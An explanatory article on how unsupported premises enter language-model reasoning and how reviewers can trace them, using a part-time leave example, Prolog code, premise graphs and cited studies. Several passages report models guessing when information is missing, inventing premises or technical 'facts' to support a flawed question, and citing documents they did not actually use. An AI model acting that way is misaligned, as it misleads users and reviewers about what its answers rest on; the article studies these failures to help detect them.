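# Tracing the premises of language-model reasoning to their sources, and what human review can fix

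## What a premise is and what it means to trace one to its source

A premise is a statement that a piece of reasoning relies on but does not derive. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reason from premises whenever they answer a question about a contract, a medical record or a company rule. Some of these premises come from documents the user supplied, and others come from model memory, the knowledge that training stored in the model's weights. Sometimes a premise comes from neither, and the model treats a plausible statement as though it were given. Tracing a premise means finding out which of these happened.

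The source text is everything the model receives for a problem, including the question, any documents and the earlier conversation. The model arrives at some reading of that text, takes premises from the reading and from memory, draws an inference and gives an answer. People can see the source text and the answer. Of the steps in between, they can see at most the written reasoning, which is the step-by-step text that a model produces before or with its answer (researchers also call it chain of thought). A premise can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

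Larger systems produce more intermediate texts between the original documents and the final output. A program that summarises a book, for example, may have a model condense each chapter and then condense the results again. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) represents such a process as a graph in which each node is a piece of text and arrows run from a step's inputs to its output. The original documents are the roots. An unsupported statement can enter at any step where a model rewrites its input, and one process in the study produced over 100,000 intermediate texts.

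### Maria's leave

A small example shows the difficulty. Under a company's policy, staff with at least one year of service may carry over up to five days of leave. Maria joined in March 2024 and works three days a week. May she carry over four days in December 2025?

On this text the answer is yes, because she has 21 months of service, which is more than a year, and four is at most five. Now suppose a model adds the premise that "part-time entitlements are reduced pro rata", meaning in proportion to time worked. Three fifths of five is three, and four is more than three, so the model answers no. Its arithmetic is correct, and its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are. The answer is wrong because of the premise the model added.

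In a hand-written logic program this could hardly happen unnoticed. Here is the policy in Prolog, a programming language built on logic:

```
service_months(maria, 21).
may_carry_over(Person, Days) :-
    service_months(Person, Months),
    Months >= 12,
    Days =< 5.
```

The program returns yes for `may_carry_over(maria, 4)`. To get a no, somebody would have to change the rule, and that change would have a line number. The program also contains unstated human choices, since someone counted the months and decided that the three-day week did not matter. The model's pro rata rule has no line number. It may appear in the written reasoning, or only as an unexplained "three".

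Laid out one by one, the model's premises look like this:

| Premise | Where a reader finds it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with at least one year of service may carry over up to five days | The policy | Stated |
| Maria joined in March 2024 | The question | Stated |
| Maria works three days a week | The question | Stated |
| A year has twelve months | Nowhere in the text; everybody knows it | Background knowledge |
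| A full working week has five days | Nowhere in the text; a common convention | Background knowledge, less securely |
| Part-time entitlements are reduced pro rata | Nowhere in the text | Hallucinated |

Background knowledge consists of facts that a competent reader may add without being told. A premise is hallucinated if the reasoning uses it as if it were given or established, but neither the source text nor acceptable background knowledge supports it.

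Research papers sometimes use "premise" a little differently. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as earlier steps that are enough to verify it, but not if any one of them is removed. A premise in this sense may itself be the conclusion of an earlier step, but the chain eventually leads back to statements that no step derives. Those are the ones with an outside source to look for. The condition about removal is useful in Maria's case. Verifying "her limit is three days" requires the five-day limit, her three-day week, the five-day full week and the pro rata rule. The step can't be verified without the rule, so the rule was a premise whether or not the model wrote it down.

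### Support and influence

The question "Where did this premise come from?" combines two questions. One is whether a passage supports the premise, meaning that the passage, read properly, states or implies it. The other is whether a passage influenced the model, meaning that it caused the model to produce the premise. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution. Two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for separate techniques, as the paper points out.

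*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for support. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is or when he was 25. The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, which a reader can check against a paragraph that gives his birth date and the release date. Maria's pro rata rule fails the test because nobody would agree that "according to the policy, part-timers get less".

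Finding out whether a passage influenced a statement requires an experiment on the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reason that if a passage led to a statement, removing the passage should substantially change the response. If "works three days a week" were removed, the model would very likely answer yes, so that clause influenced the pro rata premise without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern when a model misreads a fact. A search for influence finds the passage the model misread, even though a search for support may find nothing. The missing support is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, but someone who wants to repair the system also needs to know what influenced it.

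A model can also cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" and cite a document that says so. It may have used the document, or it may have had the answer in memory and attached a matching document afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so they count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

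In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation followed matching words, which makes it poor evidence of whether the answer came from the article or from the model's memory. This test alone does not settle which of the two was the source.

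A third meaning of "where from" is the part of the text that is enough for the same model to give the same answer again. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look for such a part, as small as possible. One use is police records, where a journalist who wants to check an officer's name would otherwise have to read 35 pages. The method is very practical for that purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the answer. Applied to Maria's wrong answer, it would return some passage from which the model again wrongly concludes "no".

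Often the most pressing question about influence is simply whether the model drew on the text it was given or on its memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) motivates this question with the case of Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. If the airline had known that the chatbot's answer did not come from its policy, it could have checked the answer against the policy. But knowing the source does not guarantee that an answer is correct. In the paper's experiments, many answers were wrong even though the model had drawn on the right source.

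### Unsupported is not the same as false

Whether a premise is true is a separate question from whether the text supports it. Many employers reduce part-time leave in proportion to hours, and if Maria's is one of them, the model's premise is true even though nothing in the text supports it.

Researchers distinguish between faithfulness and factuality. A faithfulness error is a departure from the source text, even if the statement is correct, while a factual error is a false claim about the world, whether or not the text supports it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

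*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two criteria in symbols. R is the reference text, c is a claim in the model's answer, and R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c.

- By the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains some c with R ⊭ c.
- By the factual criterion, it is hallucinated if it contains some c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific claim that is untrue.

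The criteria can disagree when R contains no evidence for c (R ⊭ c) and none against it (R ⊭ ¬c). Both accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both reject a wrong answer that contradicts the reference or a correct one with a false detail added. If a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, only the faithfulness criterion rejects it. When automatic labellers applied that criterion to 900 answers that Valjakka and colleagues had labelled by hand for factual correctness, their errors were mostly false alarms. This is a reason to choose the criterion that fits the task. For general knowledge questions, truth usually matters most, but Maria's question is about what a particular policy allows, so faithfulness comes first.

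In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue for making that choice openly. Suppose a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation would call this a hallucination, but one who works on general questions would not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference "world", what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Evaluators can then label each claim true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations.

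Under their definition, whether the model hallucinated in Maria's case depends on what the policy is. If the two lines are the company's complete rules on carrying over leave, the pro rata premise is false. If they are an excerpt from a longer handbook, the premise is unknown, and the model did not hallucinate. That is too lenient for tracing premises, because an unknown premise still changed the answer from yes to no. The definition of a hallucinated premise given above covers both cases. It still allows honest conditionals, since a model that writes "if the company reduces part-time entitlements, her limit is three days" has not treated the rule as established.

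### Where background knowledge ends

Why may the model add that a year has twelve months, but not that part-timers get less, when the text states neither? The strictest definitions come close to banning all additions. For Metropolitansky and Larson, a claim has full support only if a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. Taken literally, this would leave very few claims with full support. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of adding up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is easy, but the reader also has to know that these three films are the trilogy, and, as they note, such knowledge varies from person to person.

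Other researchers count background knowledge as a separate source. *VeriCoT* (2025) presents a system that translates each step of the written reasoning into logical formulas, a process the papers call autoformalisation. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas are consistent and what they entail, then checks whether the steps follow. All of this assumes a faithful translation, one that keeps the meaning of each sentence without adding or dropping anything. The system looks for premises that would make each step follow, takes them from the supplied text or from common sense, and labels a step "ungrounded" if it finds no sufficient set. The weakness is that if the system accepts the pro rata rule as common sense, it will treat Maria's "no" as fully grounded.

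People disagree about such cases too. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark additions in model-written summaries. They labeled each addition as unwanted, benign (clearly added, but supported by world knowledge or logic and acceptable to a reader) or questionable (people may differ). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.748 in telling clean summaries from ones with unwanted additions. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign cases counted as clean and questionable ones as a separate class. The summaries were deliberately hard ones, on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Agreement should be higher on ordinary text, but the hard cases are the ones that reach a reviewer.

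In Maria's case, one can at least argue for where to draw the line around common knowledge. A year is the same length at every company, but companies treat part-timers differently, and one would expect a leave policy to say how. A personnel manager who has only ever seen pro rata rules might still call the rule common knowledge, and no definition would prove that manager wrong, so it is sensible to ask whoever owns the policy. The five-day week lies in between. Most readers would accept it, and it matters only if the pro rata rule applies.

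### Why ordinary language blurs the trail

Even a premise that comes from the text is seldom copied word for word. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a sentence can derive from its sources into quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference, and a remaining category that includes negation. Annotators who had to find the source sentences agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on language and number of documents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the type of relation was 0.49 to 0.62. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models cite a source sentence and name the relation for every sentence they wrote. Quotation was the easiest for them, and compression and inference were much harder.

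Paraphrasing shifts meaning in small ways. "Maria has nearly two years of service" is a fair description of 21 months, but it can mislead when a rule requires two years. Merging several facts into one sentence does more damage. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a model writes that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. Two texts each mention one of the purchases, and a third mentions the healthcare strategy. The texts support the sentence only when combined, so a search that checks one passage at a time will wrongly reject it. A merged sentence can also include an invented claim. "As a part-timer with over a year's service, Maria may carry over three days" combines two facts from the text with a limit that depends on the pro rata rule, and a reader who recognises the facts may well accept the limit without checking it.

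A text can also imply a premise without stating it. The policy grants leave to staff with a year of service, and most readers conclude that newer staff get none, though no sentence rules them out. Every reader also fills gaps with unstated assumptions. The correct "yes" assumes that Maria has worked without a break since March 2024, that a part-time year counts as a full year of service, and that she has four days left to carry over. Hardly anyone would write these down, and a model's output would be unreadable if it did so for every sentence. The pro rata rule enters the reasoning in the same way.

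## How premises that nobody supplied enter the reasoning

A model sometimes hallucinates a premise because the problem lacks a fact that the answer needs. In other cases, the problem supplies the fact, but the model relies on its memory instead, or a phrase prompts it to use a rule that often goes with that phrase. Once a hallucinated premise is in the written reasoning, later steps can build on it, and training can even store it in the model's memory.

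### The text has a gap and the model answers anyway

In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner writes that a vet prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram, and asks how much to give. The question can't be answered without the dog's weight, so a model that replies with a number of milligrams has assumed a weight.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a definition of such problems. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to a question Q that the premises P entail. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

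|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1.

Removing the premise leaves a problem that no longer has exactly one answer. For example, the dose can't be determined without the dog's weight.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models answer even when they don't know because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is better than nothing however small p is. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will therefore outrank the one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks (standard test sets) that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might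 still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to decline.

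Grading explains why a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues trace its plausible wrong answers to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in the text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let anyone work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They think hallucination is avoidable, since a model could answer "I don't know". But when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

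This argument is about facts missing from memory, but the incentive is the same for facts missing from the text. If every problem in training has an answer, a reply that points out a missing premise never earns anything. (The same pressure can lead a model to invent a premise so that a formal proof succeeds.)

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, tested what such training does. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, on problems that all had answers, and rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave the models 274 other problems with missing or conflicting premises. They scored responses highest for asking for the missing premise, next highest for giving a formula with the unknown left in, and then for declining to answer. They penalised responses that stated an assumption, and most heavily penalised those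 that invented a premise without saying so. For the model Qwen3-8B, training raised the score on school mathematics from 83.69 to 93.85 but lowered the missing-premise score from 22.81 to 8.66. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the missing-premise score fell from 29.20 to 5.29.

This fits the argument about grading, but two results complicate it. The missing-premise score of a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose slightly, from 3.28 to 6.18. Qwen3-8B's score on a separate measure of plain refusal, which used another set of unanswerable problems, hardly changed (72.57 before training and 74.11 after), so the training didn't simply stop models from refusing.

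Tong and colleagues also produced the opposite effect by removing or altering a premise in about 30% of the training problems and rewarding the better kinds of response. The two Qwen models then scored 51.73 and 57.20. School mathematics scores were slightly lower, at 91.50 instead of 93.85 for the smaller model. The training reward and the test used the same categories of response, so some of the gain may come from fitting those categories.

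Kirichenko and colleagues tested how often models without such training answer anyway, using 20 models, mostly from 2024, and 20 datasets. For part of the test, they took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. Models trained to reason at length abstained (declined to give a definite answer) 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason longer generally reduced abstention further. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), size made almost no difference.

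Whether a model abstains from a problem with a gap in it depends heavily on the kind of gap. Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7% of them, o3-mini on 23.7% and DeepSeek-R1 on 16.5%. In another test they attached questions to the wrong problems, so that a problem about cookies might end with a question about how many pencils someone has. Eight of the twelve models abstained on more than 90% of these. The mismatch is visible in the text, but to notice a missing number the model has to work out what the answer requires.

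*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models on planning and tool-use tasks. GPT-5 was the most robust, but models generally handled contradictory instructions far better than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a required tool was unavailable, and Gemini models were weaker when visual information was missing.

In many cases the model does detect that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain when they should. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model identifies missing information in its written reasoning and how often it abstains in its final answer. They then trained two models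 to judge whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't.

| Model | Version | Reasoning recognises the gap | Final answer abstains | Correct on complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
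| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models still answered in more than half of the cases where they had identified the missing information in their reasoning. After training, they almost always stopped in such cases. Without training, instructing the models to check for missing information first raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%. The trained models made more mistakes on complete problems, partly because they wrongly declined to answer some of them. The trained Qwen model also still missed about a quarter of the gaps.

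So developers can greatly reduce how often premises enter this way by training models to avoid it. Getting better at solving complete problems doesn't reduce it and can make it worse. A premise is easier to trace when the model notices that information is missing and carries on anyway, because its written reasoning will often contain both that remark and the assumption it made instead.

### Memory overrides the text

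A model can also get a premise wrong even when the text states it plainly. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on turning descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams showing which activities can follow which. The four processes were sales orders, bookings, complaints and internal audits. Most companies handle these in similar ways, so the usual sequence of activities had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

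Kourani and colleagues described each process three times, in its normal order, in reverse order, and with the names of the activities shuffled but the structure unchanged. The reversed sales process, for example, starts with the order confirmation and ends with the customer's first inquiry. A model that puts the inquiry first is relying on a premise about how sales normally work, and the text contradicts that premise.

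The researchers compared each diagram with the correct diagrams for all three versions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This helps separate memory from ordinary confusion. A model that simply misunderstood a shuffled description would produce a diagram unlike any of the three. If the diagram instead closely resembles the usual process, which the description did not contain, the model very likely took the order from memory.

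They also ran everything a second time with an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely only on the input. Here are the results of three models for the shuffled complaint process:

| Model | Instruction to use only the text | Similarity to the usual process | Similarity to the described process |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.80 | 0.12 |
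| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| o4-mini | No | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The instruction led o3 to follow the described process instead of the usual one. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from the usual process but no closer to the described one, and o4-mini had already followed the text without the instruction.

Ten models each worked from two altered descriptions of four processes, which made 80 attempts. Kourani and colleagues counted 27 clear cases in which the diagram matched the usual process best without the instruction, and 13 with it. When they repeated the test with event logs, records of activities in the order they happened, the instruction reduced the count from 20 to 10. Logs leave less room for interpretation than prose, but evidently a model's memory can override them too.

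A high score on normal descriptions did not guarantee a high score on reversed or shuffled ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on normal descriptions, at 0.80, but scored only 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones. o4-mini scored 0.53, 0.64 and 0.50 respectively. Kourani and colleagues also found no direct relationship between model size and performance. An unusual order did not always cause errors, and seven of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced the reversed complaint process perfectly.

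All ten models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the comparison gives no reason to think that general ability prevents premises from entering this way. Some models followed the text much better than others of similar general ability, and only testing them on texts that depart from the norm could show which ones.

### A phrase calls up a familiar rule

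The leave example fits neither pattern, because the policy had no gap to fill and did not contradict the pro rata rule. The model probably introduced the rule because the phrase "works three days a week" often appears near such rules.

Kalai and colleagues mention a question that may work in a similar way: "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" They say some models get it wrong because it is unlike the training text. A model that answers "lead" may also have applied the rule that lead is heavier than feathers, which suits nearly every other comparison of the two materials. The words "feathers" and "lead" would then be enough to trigger the rule, even though "a pound of" makes it irrelevant.

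Direct evidence for this route is scarce. A clean experiment would need problems that are complete without the associated rule, each in two versions that differ only in the phrase suspected of triggering the rule. The closest study, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines what models do with false statements in a question. Its questions come from the technical specifications of internet protocols, so anyone can check whether a statement is true.

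Lu and colleagues generated 863 questions with about three false statements each. The model met their standard for rejecting the errors in only 92 cases (10.7%), and their standard for a hallucinated answer in 484. Even in those 484 cases, it accepted only about a quarter of the false statements and corrected or rejected the rest. Lu and colleagues also read the written reasoning and found that the model had sometimes spotted an error in the question but then made up further technical "facts" to support the question anyway.

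The counts don't prove that the text led the model to supply matching premises, although that looks very much like what happened. The 484 hallucinated answers contained an average of 5.25 false claims that the model added itself, compared with 0.73 in a set of correct answers. But a third set, consisting of wrong answers to sound questions, averaged even more, at 6.73. False statements in the question may therefore not have caused the inventions. Until somebody runs the cleaner experiment, it's hard to say how often premises enter this way or whether newer models are less prone to it.

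### Later steps build on an invention

A false premise matters more if the rest of the reasoning relies on it, however it got in. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by tampering with models' written reasoning. They collected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open models could solve. They cut off each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made a change there. They then had the same model continue from each change eight times.

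Two of the seven changes, a made-up mathematical fact and a faulty reasoning step, are especially relevant here. One problem asked for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The inserted "fact" was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model's continuation began "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem.

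This was typical. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer, and by this measure most models recovered almost perfectly. They did worse when the change came early, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning. To recover from a false fact, however, eight of the nine models wrote 11% to 66% more than they originally had, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much.

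Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" seem to help. They normally made up about 15% of sentences, and their share rose sharply right after an insertion. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, they made up only about 8% of the sentences that followed, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. But adding "Wait" after a false fact gained about one percentage point or less, perhaps because models already recovered from most false facts.

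Lu and colleagues' results look much less encouraging. They edited the written reasoning behind hallucinated answers to correct it, then let the model continue. The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the hallucination. Sometimes it accepted a correction and then made a different mistake. Expressing doubt didn't help much here either. When the model got a sound question wrong, its reasoning contained an average of 27.85 expressions like "but wait", compared with 12.73 when it answered correctly. The wrong reasoning was longer, but not by enough to explain the difference.

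Models may have ignored false statements in one study and corrections in the other because, in both cases, they returned to the answer they would have given anyway. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, while Lu and colleagues kept errors that recurred when they asked the same question several times. The subject matter probably also plays a part. A model can check a claim about two-digit numbers by doing the arithmetic, but if it recalls only part of a protocol and doesn't have the document, it can only try to recall it again. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

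The high recovery rates may also be misleading because the inserted statements came from a different model. The reasoning models sometimes reacted to these statements even when they were correct. One responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct". A model might be less likely to react to a statement it invented itself and wrote in its usual style.

With those reservations, better models have made the clearest difference on this route. When von Recum and colleagues gave the much stronger QwQ-32B tampered reasoning from the smallest model, QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of the problems, compared with 65.3% when the small model continued alone. The improvement applies to problems that the model can check as it reasons. If it can't check them, a premise that appears four times in the written reasoning may have no more support than one that appears once.

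### Training stores inventions in memory

A false statement that a model makes during training can cause errors later, even if the model retracts it and answers correctly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that, while reasoning about the world's highest mountain, writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this and correctly answers "Mount Everest". Reinforcement learning often bases the reward only on the final answer, but the reward makes the whole output more likely, including the statement about Arizona.

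This is a reasonable way to train for mathematics, since trying a wrong approach and abandoning it can lead to the solution. Doing so has little use when a question only requires remembering a fact. Yet in the six open models that Atmakuru and Goyal trained, between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact.

They trained each model on two sets of questions, one about general knowledge and one about particular articles and short books. During training they collected false facts from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question whose options included the false fact, and put it to versions of the model saved at different stages. Their memorisation score for a false fact h is

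m(h) = average recall of h after the model was rewarded for it − recall of h just before.

Recall here is 1 if the model picks the false fact and 0 if it doesn't. Training can also change other things, such as a model's general confidence, so the study also tracked false facts that had never been rewarded, which the models produced for questions outside the training set.

Recall of the rewarded inventions rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. The effect was strongest for the hardest training questions. Retracting a false fact made practically no difference, as the scores of retracted and unretracted facts differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about a fact they had been rewarded for inventing.

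An increase of five points is modest for any single fact, and picking an option in a multiple-choice test is not the same as stating it unprompted in an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, and also checked how probable the false statements were as ordinary text. That probability rose sharply after the reward and stayed up, with no comparable rise for unrewarded false statements. The reasoning contains so many false facts that even a small effect on each could add up.

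Larger models did not clearly do better. Among the four Qwen models, the largest had the lowest score on the questions about articles and books (4.44, against 5.52 to 6.14 for the others) but the highest on general knowledge (3.77, against 3.19 to 3.71). Whether developers continue to reward whole outputs for their last line probably matters more than model size. A test of whether a premise came from the text or from the model's memory could correctly identify memory as the source, even when the model had originally made the premise up.

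## Splitting the reasoning into steps and listing what each step rests on

A reviewer has to find a premise before asking where it came from. That can be hard, because facts from the text, recalled facts and conclusions look much alike in written reasoning. The usual way to start is to split the reasoning into steps and record which statements each step relies on. The result is a graph in which every step points to its premises.

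Mukherjee and colleagues call such a graph a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain (PARC). In symbols, their definition of premises, as enough to verify a step with nothing to spare, has two conditions. Let F(s | P) be 1 if the statements in P are enough to verify step s, and 0 if they are not. Then P is a premise set for s if

F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P \ {p}) = 0 for every p in P.

### Maria's leave as a graph

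Suppose the model that refused Maria her four days wrote out its reasoning in five steps. In the drawing below, S marks those steps, T marks statements from the policy or the question, and B marks background knowledge. Each statement rests on the ones indented directly beneath it.

```
S5  No, four days is too many
├─ T5  She wants to carry over four days
└─ S4  Her limit is three days
   ├─ T4  She works three days a week
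   ├─ B2  A full working week has five days
   ├─ S3  Part-time entitlements are reduced pro rata
   └─ S2  Her length of service allows up to five days
      ├─ T1  Staff with a year of service may carry over up to five days
      └─ S1  She has 21 months of service, which is over a year
         ├─ T2  She joined in March 2024
         ├─ T3  The question is about December 2025
         └─ B1  A year has twelve months
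```

Every branch ends in the text or in background knowledge except the one that ends in S3. S3 is one of the model's own steps but rests on nothing, so it is the premise to investigate. The graph also shows that S4 and S5 depend on S3, while S1 and S2 do not. If the reviewer strikes out S3, then S4 no longer follows, and S2 and T5 together give the answer yes.

### Finding the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of having a model find the links. In the aggregative approach, the model is given the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic approach, it takes one earlier step at a time and decides whether the new step relies on it. A 20-step solution has 190 such pairs to check. Testing pairs also fits the definition less well, because premises often support a step only in combination. For example, S4 doesn't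 follow from either the pro rata rule or the three-day week alone.

Recall is the share of the true premises that the model finds, and precision is the share of its listed premises that are true ones. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o had 94% recall and 89% precision when it listed premises all at once. Testing pairs raised recall to 99% but lowered precision to 75%, because the model often included premises of premises. On solutions with planted errors, testing pairs was worse on both measures, with 79% recall compared with 95% for listing premises all at once.

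To build the test set, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four mathematics collections, and sampled both right and wrong solutions. They also had GPT-4o plant errors in right solutions and adjust the later steps to match. This produced 607 solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference lists of premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found problems with 4 of 71 premise annotations and 5 of 71 error annotations. The scores below for listing premises all at once therefore mostly measure agreement with o1-preview.

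| Model | Grade-school problems: precision | Grade-school problems: recall | Competition problems: precision | Competition problems: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important. An extra premise only gives the checker more to read, but a missing one can make a sound step look unfounded and affect the steps that build on it. That is right for checking a single step, but extra links can mislead a reviewer who is following an error through the graph. If the model had wrongly linked S2 to the pro rata rule, the reviewer would have discarded a good step along with the rule.

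### Sound steps on bad premises

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how errors spread. A model miscopies the fraction 2/5 from a problem as 3/5, then makes an algebra mistake and arrives at 5x = 9x − 20. In the next step, it validly derives x = 5 from this wrong equation.

Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise. S4 in Maria's case is another example. About a fifth of the steps in the paper's test set were accumulation errors, and slightly more contained an error of their own.

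Their method checks each step in three stages. A model first checks the step alone for calculation errors. Given only the question, the step and the step's premises, it then judges whether the step follows, assuming the premises are correct. Finally, a program goes through the links and marks any otherwise correct step that rests on an incorrect one.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that models judge steps 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately with premise links than with the whole solution so far in view. Some of their detailed results fall outside that range. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on grade-school problems, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on competition problems. The largest improvement was in recognising accumulated errors. In wrong solutions to grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of them with the whole solution in view and 57.5% with premise links. Much of this improvement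 probably comes from the program that follows the links, since the model no longer has to notice inherited errors itself.

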